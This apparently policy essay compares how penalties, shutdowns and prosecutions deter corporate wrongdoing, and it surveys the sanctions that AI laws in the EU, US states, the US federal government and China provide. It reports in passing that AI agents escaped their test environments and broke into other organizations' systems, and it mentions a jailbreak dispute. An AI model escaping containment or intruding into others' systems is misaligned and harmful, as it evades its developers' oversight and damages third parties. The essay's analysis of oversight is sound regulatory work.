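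The later penalties were a $5.45 million fine and a $28 million criminal settlement, which together equaled about 5.5 percent of what the shutdown cost. NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) calls the fine the largest the agency had ever proposed. The outage reduced FirstEnergy's 2003 earnings by 56 cents a share, while the two payments reduced its 2005 earnings by 10 cents a share. Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the company could not legally pass either payment on to its customers.

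The NRC could have sought up to about $75 million for the main violation, running the reactor with a leak from May 2000 to February 2002, according to its penalty letter, *EA-05-071* (2005). It chose $5 million, partly because the outage had already cost the company so much. Four other violations, all willful, added $110,000 to $120,000 each. One concerned records stating that workers had cleaned and inspected the entire lid when they had not. The legal cap halved the penalty for that violation to $110,000, less than the value of three hours of a large reactor's output.

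Not all of the $608 million was a sanction, because the reactor could not have run with a hole in its lid anyway. FirstEnergy finished work on the lid during 2002. In 2003 it improved pumps and leak detection, then concentrated on the management and staff problems that the NRC wanted resolved before a restart. The NRC's demands added at most roughly $310 million in 2003, the total cost for that year, since some of the engineering work was necessary regardless.

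The cost of repairing a defect can tempt a company to hide it. Suppose a company suspects a fault that would cost $300 million in repairs and lost output. If it tells the regulator, it pays $300 million for certain. If it hides the fault and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, it expects to pay only $150 million. To make honesty cheaper, the regulator must add a penalty of more than $300 million, on top of the cost of the repair, when it catches a company hiding a fault. By this measure, fines of $110,000 for false records are far too small, while a second year of shutdown at Davis-Besse was about the right size.

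The company did face such a choice in August 2001. Other plants had found cracked nozzles in their reactor lids, and the NRC asked operators to inspect for cracks by December 31 or justify waiting. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company sent five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough for it to wait until its scheduled shutdown. The department said the penalty reflected the revenue the company gained by misleading the NRC and delaying inspections. If the fines of about $23 million are a fair measure of that revenue, the company took a large risk for a small gain, probably because its managers did not expect anyone to find anything serious.

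They also had some reason to doubt that the NRC would close the plant. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut it down, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The Toledo Blade editorial *Davis-Besse stirs again* (2004) blamed the delay on officials' concern for FirstEnergy's finances. The NRC has since written that it would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. That is plausible, but it means the threat of a shutdown depended on the company telling the truth, and the threat gave the company a reason not to.

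Criminal cases against individuals were slower still. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor, and four other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen* (2010). A jury convicted the engineer David Geisen and acquitted the contractor, Rodney Cook, the Justice Department announced. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). He was sentenced more than six years after the reactor shut down, while the company had been paying for the shutdown since the first day.

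### Owners lose, but managers decide

A shutdown that costs the owners $600 million may cost the manager who caused it very little. Suppose a manager will earn a $50,000 bonus if the plant keeps running until its scheduled outage, and she can ensure that by signing a false inspection report. The chance that somebody will discover the lie is 10 percent. If so, she will lose her job and some savings in company shares, which together are worth $320,000 to her. Her expected loss is $32,000, which is less than the bonus, so she will sign if she cares only about money.

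If discovery also carries a one in ten chance of prison, which she would pay $2 million to avoid, her expected loss rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $20,000, to $52,000. She no longer signs, so a small risk of prison can change a decision that an enormous loss to the company did not.

The owners' expected loss is 10 percent of $600 million, or $60 million. If they understood the risk, they would spend $1 million on an independent inspection or stop paying bonuses for uninterrupted operation. The threat of losing a license influences managers through the owners who supervise them, while the threat of prison influences managers directly. It is hard to predict how well owners will supervise, because shareholders in a large company rarely know how it inspects a reactor lid, and their directors may hear only what managers tell them.

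A bar order also applies to the manager personally and can come sooner than prison. The NRC barred Geisen almost two years before his conviction. If the manager in the example had a 50 percent chance of being barred once caught, and a bar would cost her $1 million in earnings, that risk would add $50,000 to her expected loss, more than the risk of prison does.

### Ranbaxy and BP

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, lost permission to sell some of its products years before it pleaded guilty to a crime. In 2008 the FDA barred imports of more than 30 of its drugs because of problems at two factories in India. A consent decree followed in 2012. In May 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud (Eban 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*). The company paid $150 million in criminal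 fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG 2013, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*). Prosecutors called this the largest financial penalty against a generic drug company for violations of the federal drug law (Tucker 2013, *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*).

The import ban did not cover everything Ranbaxy sold. In November 2011 the FDA let the company launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug, from a factory in New Jersey. The decision was reasonable if that factory was sound, and it gave patients a cheaper medicine, but it also meant that a company under investigation for lying to the FDA could still win one of the most valuable approvals in the industry.

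Neither the ban nor the guilty plea fixed the company quickly. The FDA barred products from another Ranbaxy factory in September 2013, four months after the plea, and from a fourth in January 2014. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) mentions the company's statement that the conduct in the plea had occurred several years earlier and that current management had cooperated. The later bans suggest that a few years under new top managers is not enough to change how factories operate.

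Ranbaxy's owners at the time of the violations did not bear most of the losses. The founding family agreed in June 2008 to sell control to the Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, three months before the import ban. Daiichi Sankyo later won compensation after persuading an arbitration tribunal that the sellers had concealed how serious the investigations were. A more careful buyer would pay less for a company with a bad record, which would shift the loss back to the owners responsible, but only if the record is visible before the sale.

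After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government restricted only part of BP's business. The drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal counts, including manslaughter, and to pay $4 billion. Later that month the EPA suspended it from new federal contracts, which also prevented it from winning new federal oil leases. BP kept its existing leases and went on producing oil throughout the suspension, which ended in March 2014 when BP accepted five years of outside monitoring.

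The government had also imposed a moratorium on deepwater drilling for several months in 2010. It stopped other companies' rigs as well as BP's, including those of companies with good safety records. A moratorium on a whole industry can be a sensible precaution when nobody knows whether other companies have the same fault, but it is a poor deterrent because it stops careful companies along with careless ones.

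| | Davis-Besse | Ranbaxy | BP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission lost | Reactor shut for about 25 months | US imports of more than 30 drugs, from 2008 | New federal contracts and leases for about 16 months |
| Cost of losing it | About $608 million, including repairs | Lost sales, hard to separate from other causes | Lost contracts and leases, hard to value |
| Criminal payment | $28 million | $150 million | $4 billion |
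| Civil payment | $5.45 million | $350 million | $5.5 billion in water pollution penalties |
| Individuals | Three prosecuted; Geisen confined to his home for four months | None charged | Several charged; none went to prison |

Davis-Besse supports the view that lost operating time costs a company more than punishment does, but the other two cases are inconclusive. BP's criminal payment alone was more than six times the total cost of the Davis-Besse shutdown. The contract suspension probably cost BP much less than its fines, because a restriction on part of a business hurts only in proportion to the size of that part.

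### How managers respond

In a 1991 study, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite asked the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes how likely the authorities were to detect and punish violations, and how much the punishment would hurt. They then compared the answers with how well each home complied. Compliance was modestly related to the perceived chance of detection but not to the perceived severity of punishment. The result counts against relying on any severe but unlikely sanction, whether prison or revocation. However, the nursing homes seldom faced either, so the study provides little evidence about managers who have seen a competitor closed.

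For a 2005 article, Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms about severe environmental penalties imposed on others in their industries. Only 42 percent could identify the particular case they were asked about, though 89 percent could name some enforcement action against another firm. Sixty-three percent said they had done something about their own compliance after hearing of such cases. Thornton and her colleagues concluded that the news mostly reassured firms already following the rules that they were not foolish to do so, and reminded them to check their routines.

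The survey relied on firms' own reports, and a manager is unlikely to tell a researcher that a rival's punishment had no effect on him. Still, it suggests that a closure would work partly as a reminder. Managers are more likely to hear about a plant that has been shut for two years than about an engineer's sentence, because customers, lenders and competitors all notice the closed plant.

In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students and executives short scenarios in which a manager could fix prices, pay a bribe, falsify sales figures or break pollution rules, and asked what they would do. Participants who thought the act was morally wrong had little intention of doing it, and the threat of sanctions made hardly any difference to them. Those with weaker moral objections responded to the threats. This pattern matches Braithwaite's account of executives with mixed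 motives, although saying what one would do in a scenario is much easier than refusing a real boss.

The wider research on certainty and severity also supports this. Scholz limits his finding about the size of penalties to "the normal range of administrative punishments", so it may not hold outside that range. He also says that managers most easily overlook infrequent but very costly risks. The managers at Davis-Besse could have avoided an outage that cost hundreds of millions of dollars by cleaning and inspecting the lid properly, so they would have benefited if someone had drawn their attention to it two years earlier.

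Scholz nevertheless wants regulators to have very large penalties, both to move firms that refuse to cooperate and because the largest credible threat determines how much an agency can obtain in bargaining with everyone else. The threat's credibility is important. In *The Global Economy, Economic Crisis, and White-Collar Crime*, the criminologists Neal Shover and Peter Grabosky argue that fewer people are tempted to offend when they believe the authorities are vigilant, able to detect violations and likely to punish them. Their five causes of white-collar crime include this belief, the supply of tempting opportunities and the strength of a company's own controls, but not the harshness of the punishment.

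None of these studies compares prison with the loss of a license. They do suggest that a mild sanction likely to be applied will often deter more than either, and that the more effective of the two severe sanctions is the one managers expect.

### Whether conviction kills firms

Companies and their lawyers often describe a criminal conviction as a "corporate death penalty," and their usual example is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had employed about 85,000 people worldwide. Prosecutors charged it in March 2002 with obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron, the energy company that had collapsed the previous year. A jury convicted it that June. The fine was only $500,000, but the SEC does not let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in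 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

In a 2013 law review article, Gabriel Markoff challenged the general claim that a criminal conviction alone puts a company out of business. He looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. Most of the companies convicted in that decade stayed in business.

Markoff's result fits the idea that Andersen collapsed because it lost permission to do its main work. But prosecutors know which convictions would make a company lose its license or its government customers, and they often avoid those convictions. FirstEnergy's deferred prosecution agreement spared it a conviction, and Pfizer's subsidiary pleaded guilty so that the parent did not have to. The companies Markoff studied are therefore mostly ones that prosecutors and defense lawyers expected to survive. His evidence shows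 that companies usually survive a conviction if they keep their license, but not how many would fail if they lost it too.

Even Andersen is not a clean test, because the accusation alone might have destroyed it. Hundreds of clients left before the verdict because they did not want their accounts certified by an auditor that might soon be a felon or was already known for failure. An auditor's business depends on its reputation. An electricity company's depends on it less, since customers do not usually know which plant their power comes from. For most licensed firms, a scandal without the loss of a license would do much less damage than it did to Andersen.

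The reversal of the conviction also shows why revocation is risky. A fine can be repaid with interest, and a prisoner who wins an appeal can be released, but a firm cannot be rebuilt once its staff and clients have left. The more likely a sanction is to destroy a firm, the more important it is that the regulator gets the facts right before imposing it.

### The case for prison

The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reports that Greg White, the federal prosecutor in the Davis-Besse case, defended the $28 million settlement by saying, "Corporations don't go to prison." The newspaper compared the sum with FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million, and Dennis Kucinich, a congressman from Ohio, called it a slap on the wrist. A company can pay a fine with its shareholders' money and can often cover its managers' legal bills, but managers have to serve their own prison sentences.

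Prison is also the only threat left when a firm has nothing to lose. The Peanut Corporation of America, a small company whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 linked to nine deaths, filed for bankruptcy within weeks of the recall. By then, fining the company or taking away its permits would have been pointless. Its president, Stewart Parnell, had known of positive salmonella tests and kept shipping, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. A business like his may be worth less than the harm it can do, in which case the threat of losing it is not a sufficient deterrent. The owner may also be able to start again under another name, unless the regulator keeps track of people as well as companies.

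The threat of revocation is also hard to believe when the public depends on the firm, because closing it could cut off people's electricity or medicine. Prosecutors can charge a manager without interrupting either. If the owners are sure that the firm will never lose its license, revocation gives them no reason to supervise their managers more closely, and a small chance of prison may be the most serious threat anyone in the company faces.

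But that chance is usually very small, and smaller still for senior managers. Kucinich also objected that prosecutors had indicted only midlevel staff. The further a manager is from the false report, the harder it is to prove that she knew about it, and senior managers can arrange not to know. Parnell ran a small company and had written incriminating emails himself. In a large company, the person who goes to trial is more likely to be someone like Geisen, who had written misleading captions for photographs of the reactor lid. Engineers who see that they risk prosecution while their superiors earn the bonuses may refuse to sign false reports, which is useful, but such cases don't deter their superiors.

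Prison therefore works best against lies, which usually come from identifiable people and which a shutdown may encourage. Losing operating time is the better deterrent to neglect, such as years of poor cleaning and inspection, because there may be no single person guilty of a crime. A regulator that could have only one of these penalties would do better with the power to stop operations, because neglect is more common than fraud and the agency can use that power without a jury.

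### Lost operating time without revocation

At Davis-Besse the company lost two years of operation without the NRC suspending or revoking its license. The agency's confirmatory action letter listed six things the company had agreed to do before restarting. According to the restart approval, the NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004), a special panel then drew up a checklist of further problems, added to it three times as inspectors found more, and held the plant to it until March 2004. The NRC approved the restart with a confirmatory order requiring independent assessments every year for five years. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the NRC also assigned three full-time inspectors to the plant, where most plants have two.

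Peach Bottom's two-year outage, under a formal order, cost about $250 million in late-1980s dollars. Davis-Besse's outage, under a letter, lasted about as long and cost more even after adjusting for inflation. The cost came from the time the plants were shut down, and the legal form of the restriction made little difference.

Formal revocation would add the loss of the business, though the owner may be able to sell the plant. Suppose a reactor is worth $2 billion to its owner and a forced sale brings in 25 percent less. The owner loses $500 million, which is less than the two-year outage cost at Davis-Besse. Revocation is far worse for a firm like Andersen, which has little to sell because its value lies in its people and reputation.

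The two sanctions differ most in whether the firm gains from delay. A shut plant loses money every day until it satisfies the regulator, so its owner wants to finish quickly. A firm that keeps its license while it fights revocation can keep operating until the case ends, so it wants the case to last. Morris & Dickson's case lasted almost six years.

Waiting is also easier for officials than acting. To revoke a license, someone at the agency must sign an order, defend it at a hearing and take the blame if customers suffer. To keep a stopped plant closed, officials need only decline to approve the restart. In late 2001, the NRC was unwilling to order the running Davis-Besse reactor to shut down six weeks early, but once the reactor was down, it kept it down for two years.

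This suggests that the threat of lost operating time is more believable than the threat of revocation, and managers have seen the former carried out. The NRC has apparently never revoked the license of an operating power reactor as a punishment, so if revocation deters reactor operators, it does so only because they can imagine it. Revocation may still matter, since a company cooperates with a letter partly because it knows that an order could follow. But most of the deterrence probably comes from the regulator's right to be satisfied before a stopped activity restarts. A regulator has that right only if the law or the license requires its consent for the restart.

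## Which sanctions AI laws already provide

The NRC could keep Davis-Besse shut because the company needed the agency's approval to restart the reactor. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States generally requires a frontier AI developer to get a regulator's approval before it releases a model, so regulators there generally cannot block a release by withholding approval until the developer satisfies them.

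Among AI laws, the EU's AI Act provides the widest range of sanctions. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws that rely on disclosure, audits and fines. The US federal government has no statute on frontier AI, but it has used export and consumer law. China requires many public AI services to file with the authorities before they launch.

| Rung | EU AI Act | US states | US federal government | China's generative AI rules |
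|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Yes, in use since August 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports in California and New York | Inquiry under consumer law | Providers must explain their data and algorithms to inspectors |
| Inspection | Evaluation of the model | Yearly outside audits in Illinois | None compulsory | Security assessment before filing |
| Warning | Request to comply | None | Letters under consumer or export law | Warning or public criticism |
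| Negotiated order | Commitments the Commission makes binding | Only by settling a lawsuit | Consent order under consumer law | None |
| Civil penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million, from January 2027 | Mainly for breaking an earlier order or export rules | Under cybersecurity and data laws |
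| Suspension | Restriction or withdrawal of a model | None in California or New York | Export license requirement, used in June 2026 | Order to suspend the service |
| Revocation | Recall of a model, but no license to revoke | No license to revoke | No license to revoke | Loss of business permits under cybersecurity law |
| Bar on a person | None | None | None for AI work | None in these rules |
| Criminal referral | None in the Act | None in these laws | Only under general laws, such as those on false statements and exports | For conduct that is already a crime |

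### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office (Orrick, 2024). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

If the AI Office suspects that a developer tests its models in computer systems they could break out of, it can start with an informal "structured dialogue", then formally request documents. *Article 91*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate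 a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with particular duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, much as the NRC does with a confirmatory order.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request to take these measures. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to developers that give misleading answers, refuse access to a model or breach the underlying duties. Before setting a fine, the Commission must hear the developer and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce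 or increase the fine.

A developer facing a recall could fairly object that the AI Act sets a looser test for recalling a model than for demanding steps to reduce a risk, even though recall is the harsher measure. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can demand such steps only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a restriction or recall needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires proportionate measures in any case, so the Commission would be unwise to recall a model without strong evidence.

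Even a recall is narrower than revoking a license. It applies to one model, so the developer can keep selling its other models and release a successor without prior approval. When the FDA withdraws a medicine, the company can likewise keep selling its other medicines, but it cannot sell a replacement until the FDA approves it.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. In one set, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. August 24 seems the more likely date for the requests, since it comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for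 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he represents AI providers in dealings with the office. Mondaq gives August 29, which was a Saturday.

The Commission has also publicly threatened the harshest measure, a recall. Over the summer, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

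Its actual steps have been milder. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission sent both companies more questions on November 6, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. By early December the Commission had apparently announced no model evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers.

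Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the first actions are always requests for information, though investigations are also possible. Responsive regulation usually begins this way. But the agents had already damaged other companies, and the danger of an activity is a good reason to start with a stronger measure. An evaluation would be a sensible next step, because it would give the Commission facts it lacks without taking a model away from anyone.

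Those facts are hard to get by asking. Developers must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had done so. But she said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If the AI Office excused companies for not reporting events they never knew about, as the NRC does, a developer that monitored its agents badly would have fewer incidents to report and face fewer penalties. The office therefore needs to punish poor monitoring as a separate violation.

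The developers may also argue that the Act does not cover what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press say the incidents fall under this exemption. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which is a poor description of an accidental escape. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on the market, because its developer then had a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The case is much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company could use, even if that model was more dangerous.

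Several campaign groups want the Commission to escalate. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. They also asked for staff who can check developers' claims about computing power and test results, since the strictest duties now depend on developers' own declarations.

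Separate rules carry higher fines. On December 2 the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps the same day, but under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

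### State laws and the size of their fines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

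SB 53 resembles the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite found in American coal mines, except that no state official has to approve a company's safety framework. A company can lower its legal risk by promising less, although customers and reporters can read what it has promised.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, includes a small escalation. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 was much stronger. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the weaker terms before signing the bill.

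Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits, which could reveal violations that a company would not report itself. California's 2026 laws cover independent verification organizations (SB 813) and AI auditors (AB 1405). Auditors make detection more likely only if they are willing to upset the company that pays them.

The fines are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue and a $3 million fine about 24 minutes. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

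The $65 billion is an unaudited rate, not turnover booked over a year. The difference matters in Europe because the cap on fines is a percentage of the previous financial year's turnover, so it lags behind a growing company's revenue. If a developer booked $6.5 billion last year and now earns at ten times that rate, the Commission can fine it at most $195 million, little more than one day's current revenue.

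Suppose a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue could release a model one week sooner by skipping a required safety test, and the model would add 5 percent to its revenue. The extra week would bring in about $62.5 million, before the cost of running the model. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. A fine of $195 million would deter it if the chance of detection and punishment were above 32 percent, and a fine of $1.95 billion if it were above about 3 percent.

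A state attorney general could raise the total penalty by counting each false statement or missed report as a separate violation, as federal prosecutors do with suspicious drug orders. It would take 63 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel the gain in this example, and a skipped test would more likely count as one. A state lawsuit would probably hurt a large developer mainly through publicity and the evidence that came out in court.

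### An accord, an inquiry and an export order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it directly.

The accord might still have some legal effect through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises, such as those in a privacy policy, as a deceptive practice. A developer that falsely told customers it followed the accord could face the same charge. The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

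The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can obtain an order, often by consent, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. This gives it two steps of escalation, but it has to show that a company deceived or unfairly injured consumers. It would therefore find it hard to act against a company that had been honest about a dangerous model.

The nearest American equivalent to a suspension came from export law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required an export license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the dispute was over a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic said the order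 was based on a misunderstanding.

CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government first let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) includes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity.

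The order went from suspension to settlement in 18 days, while the DEA's case against Morris & Dickson took almost six years. If a suspension stopped a tenth of the revenue of a developer earning $65 billion a year, the developer would lose about $320 million in 18 days, far more than any state fine.

The department could act quickly because it did not have to give Anthropic notice and a chance to comply. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(c), which contains that requirement. Export law also concerns who gets access to a technology, not whether the technology is safe, so the department would have a weaker basis for acting against a model that was dangerous mainly to Americans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

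In March 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it generally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge paused the designation, and the lawsuit continues. Like the EPA's power to bar polluters from federal contracts, such a designation can badly hurt a company. But a developer can learn from it how to behave more safely only if the government ties it to a safety rule.

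### What Congress might add

Several bills would let the government stop a model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, and in September 2026 they pressed congressional leaders to vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) also describes the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Anthropic has circulated its own draft.

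| Proposal | Who would decide | When a model would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | The developer has not taken part in the department's evaluation program |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
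| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | It poses an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by setting up an agency | Advanced development pauses until the agency exists |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to requiring a license, since a developer could not deploy an advanced system without joining its evaluation program. The developer would have to take part in the evaluation but would not have to pass it. The minimum penalty for violations is $1 million a day, about half a percent of the daily revenue of a company earning $65 billion a year.

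The FRONTIER Act would reach further into a company than the EU can, because its emergency orders could cover training and internal use. It also provides for incident reports and independent audits. But the requirement that the danger be "imminent" would make emergency orders difficult to use. Critics complained that the DEA's similar test for immediate suspensions was almost unusable against wholesalers. A developer with weak security may be dangerous for months before anyone can show that a catastrophe is close.

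Anthropic's draft is narrower still, because the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent threat within 72 hours. A judge would protect developers from rash or political orders, and courts can act within days in an emergency. But the draft forbids any other agency or official from suspending a model, which would rule out another order like the one Anthropic received in June.

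The bills also differ in how much state law they would override. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them too. If Congress replaced the states' fines and audits with an emergency power alone, the United States would have a harsh sanction for catastrophes but almost none for filing misleading reports. A single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow, but it would need its own fines to be an improvement.

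Lawmakers have also started to consider penalties for individuals. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. The bill would fill one of the clearest gaps in existing AI laws, which don't stop an engineer who deliberately turned off a safeguard from taking the same job at a competitor.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

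### China's filing rule

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to licensing AI services. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Companies generally wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so in practice acceptance works as permission.

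If a provider breaks the rules, officials first apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data protection and other laws. If those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. These sanctions form a recognizable enforcement pyramid, but many of the requirements concern political content, and a provider would find it hard to contest an order in court.

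Chinese officials can hold up a launch by not accepting the provider's filing. The NRC had the same advantage at Davis-Besse. The rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not have covered an escape from a laboratory like those at OpenAI and Anthropic if the model was still unreleased.

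## What a frontier AI regulator would need

Each level of an enforcement pyramid depends on something lawmakers have to provide beforehand. An AI regulator could not set up a licensing system, assemble a team of inspectors or acquire the right to approve a restart during an emergency.

| Sanction or task | What the regulator needs | What this could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Standards that a developer can violate | Written duties on containment, monitoring, security and reporting |
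| Detection | Inspectors and compulsory incident reports | Access to logs and staff, including for unreleased models |
| Stopping a danger | Interim orders that take effect before a hearing | An order within hours |
| Civil penalty | Fines that grow with the company and the violation | A share of current revenue, charged for each day |
| Suspension | A permission it can withdraw in parts | Separate consent for training, internal use and release |
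| Revocation | A permission it can withdraw altogether | A license for the company as well as its models |
| Any loss of service | Continuity for customers | An older model or another supplier to fall back on |
| Criminal referral | A channel to prosecutors | Trained investigators and a written agreement with the Justice Department |
| All of these | Fair hearings | Technical help for judges, strict deadlines and protection for trade secrets |

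### Standards, inspectors and speed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar foundation before the 2026 incidents. It calls for a process for setting safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and for some way to make developers comply. The standards it suggests are mostly procedures, such as assessing a model's dangerous capabilities, letting outside experts examine it and monitoring it after release. An inspector can check whether a developer followed these procedures much more easily than whether a model is safe enough, so a new regulator would do better to start by citing firms for skipped procedures than for misjudged risks.

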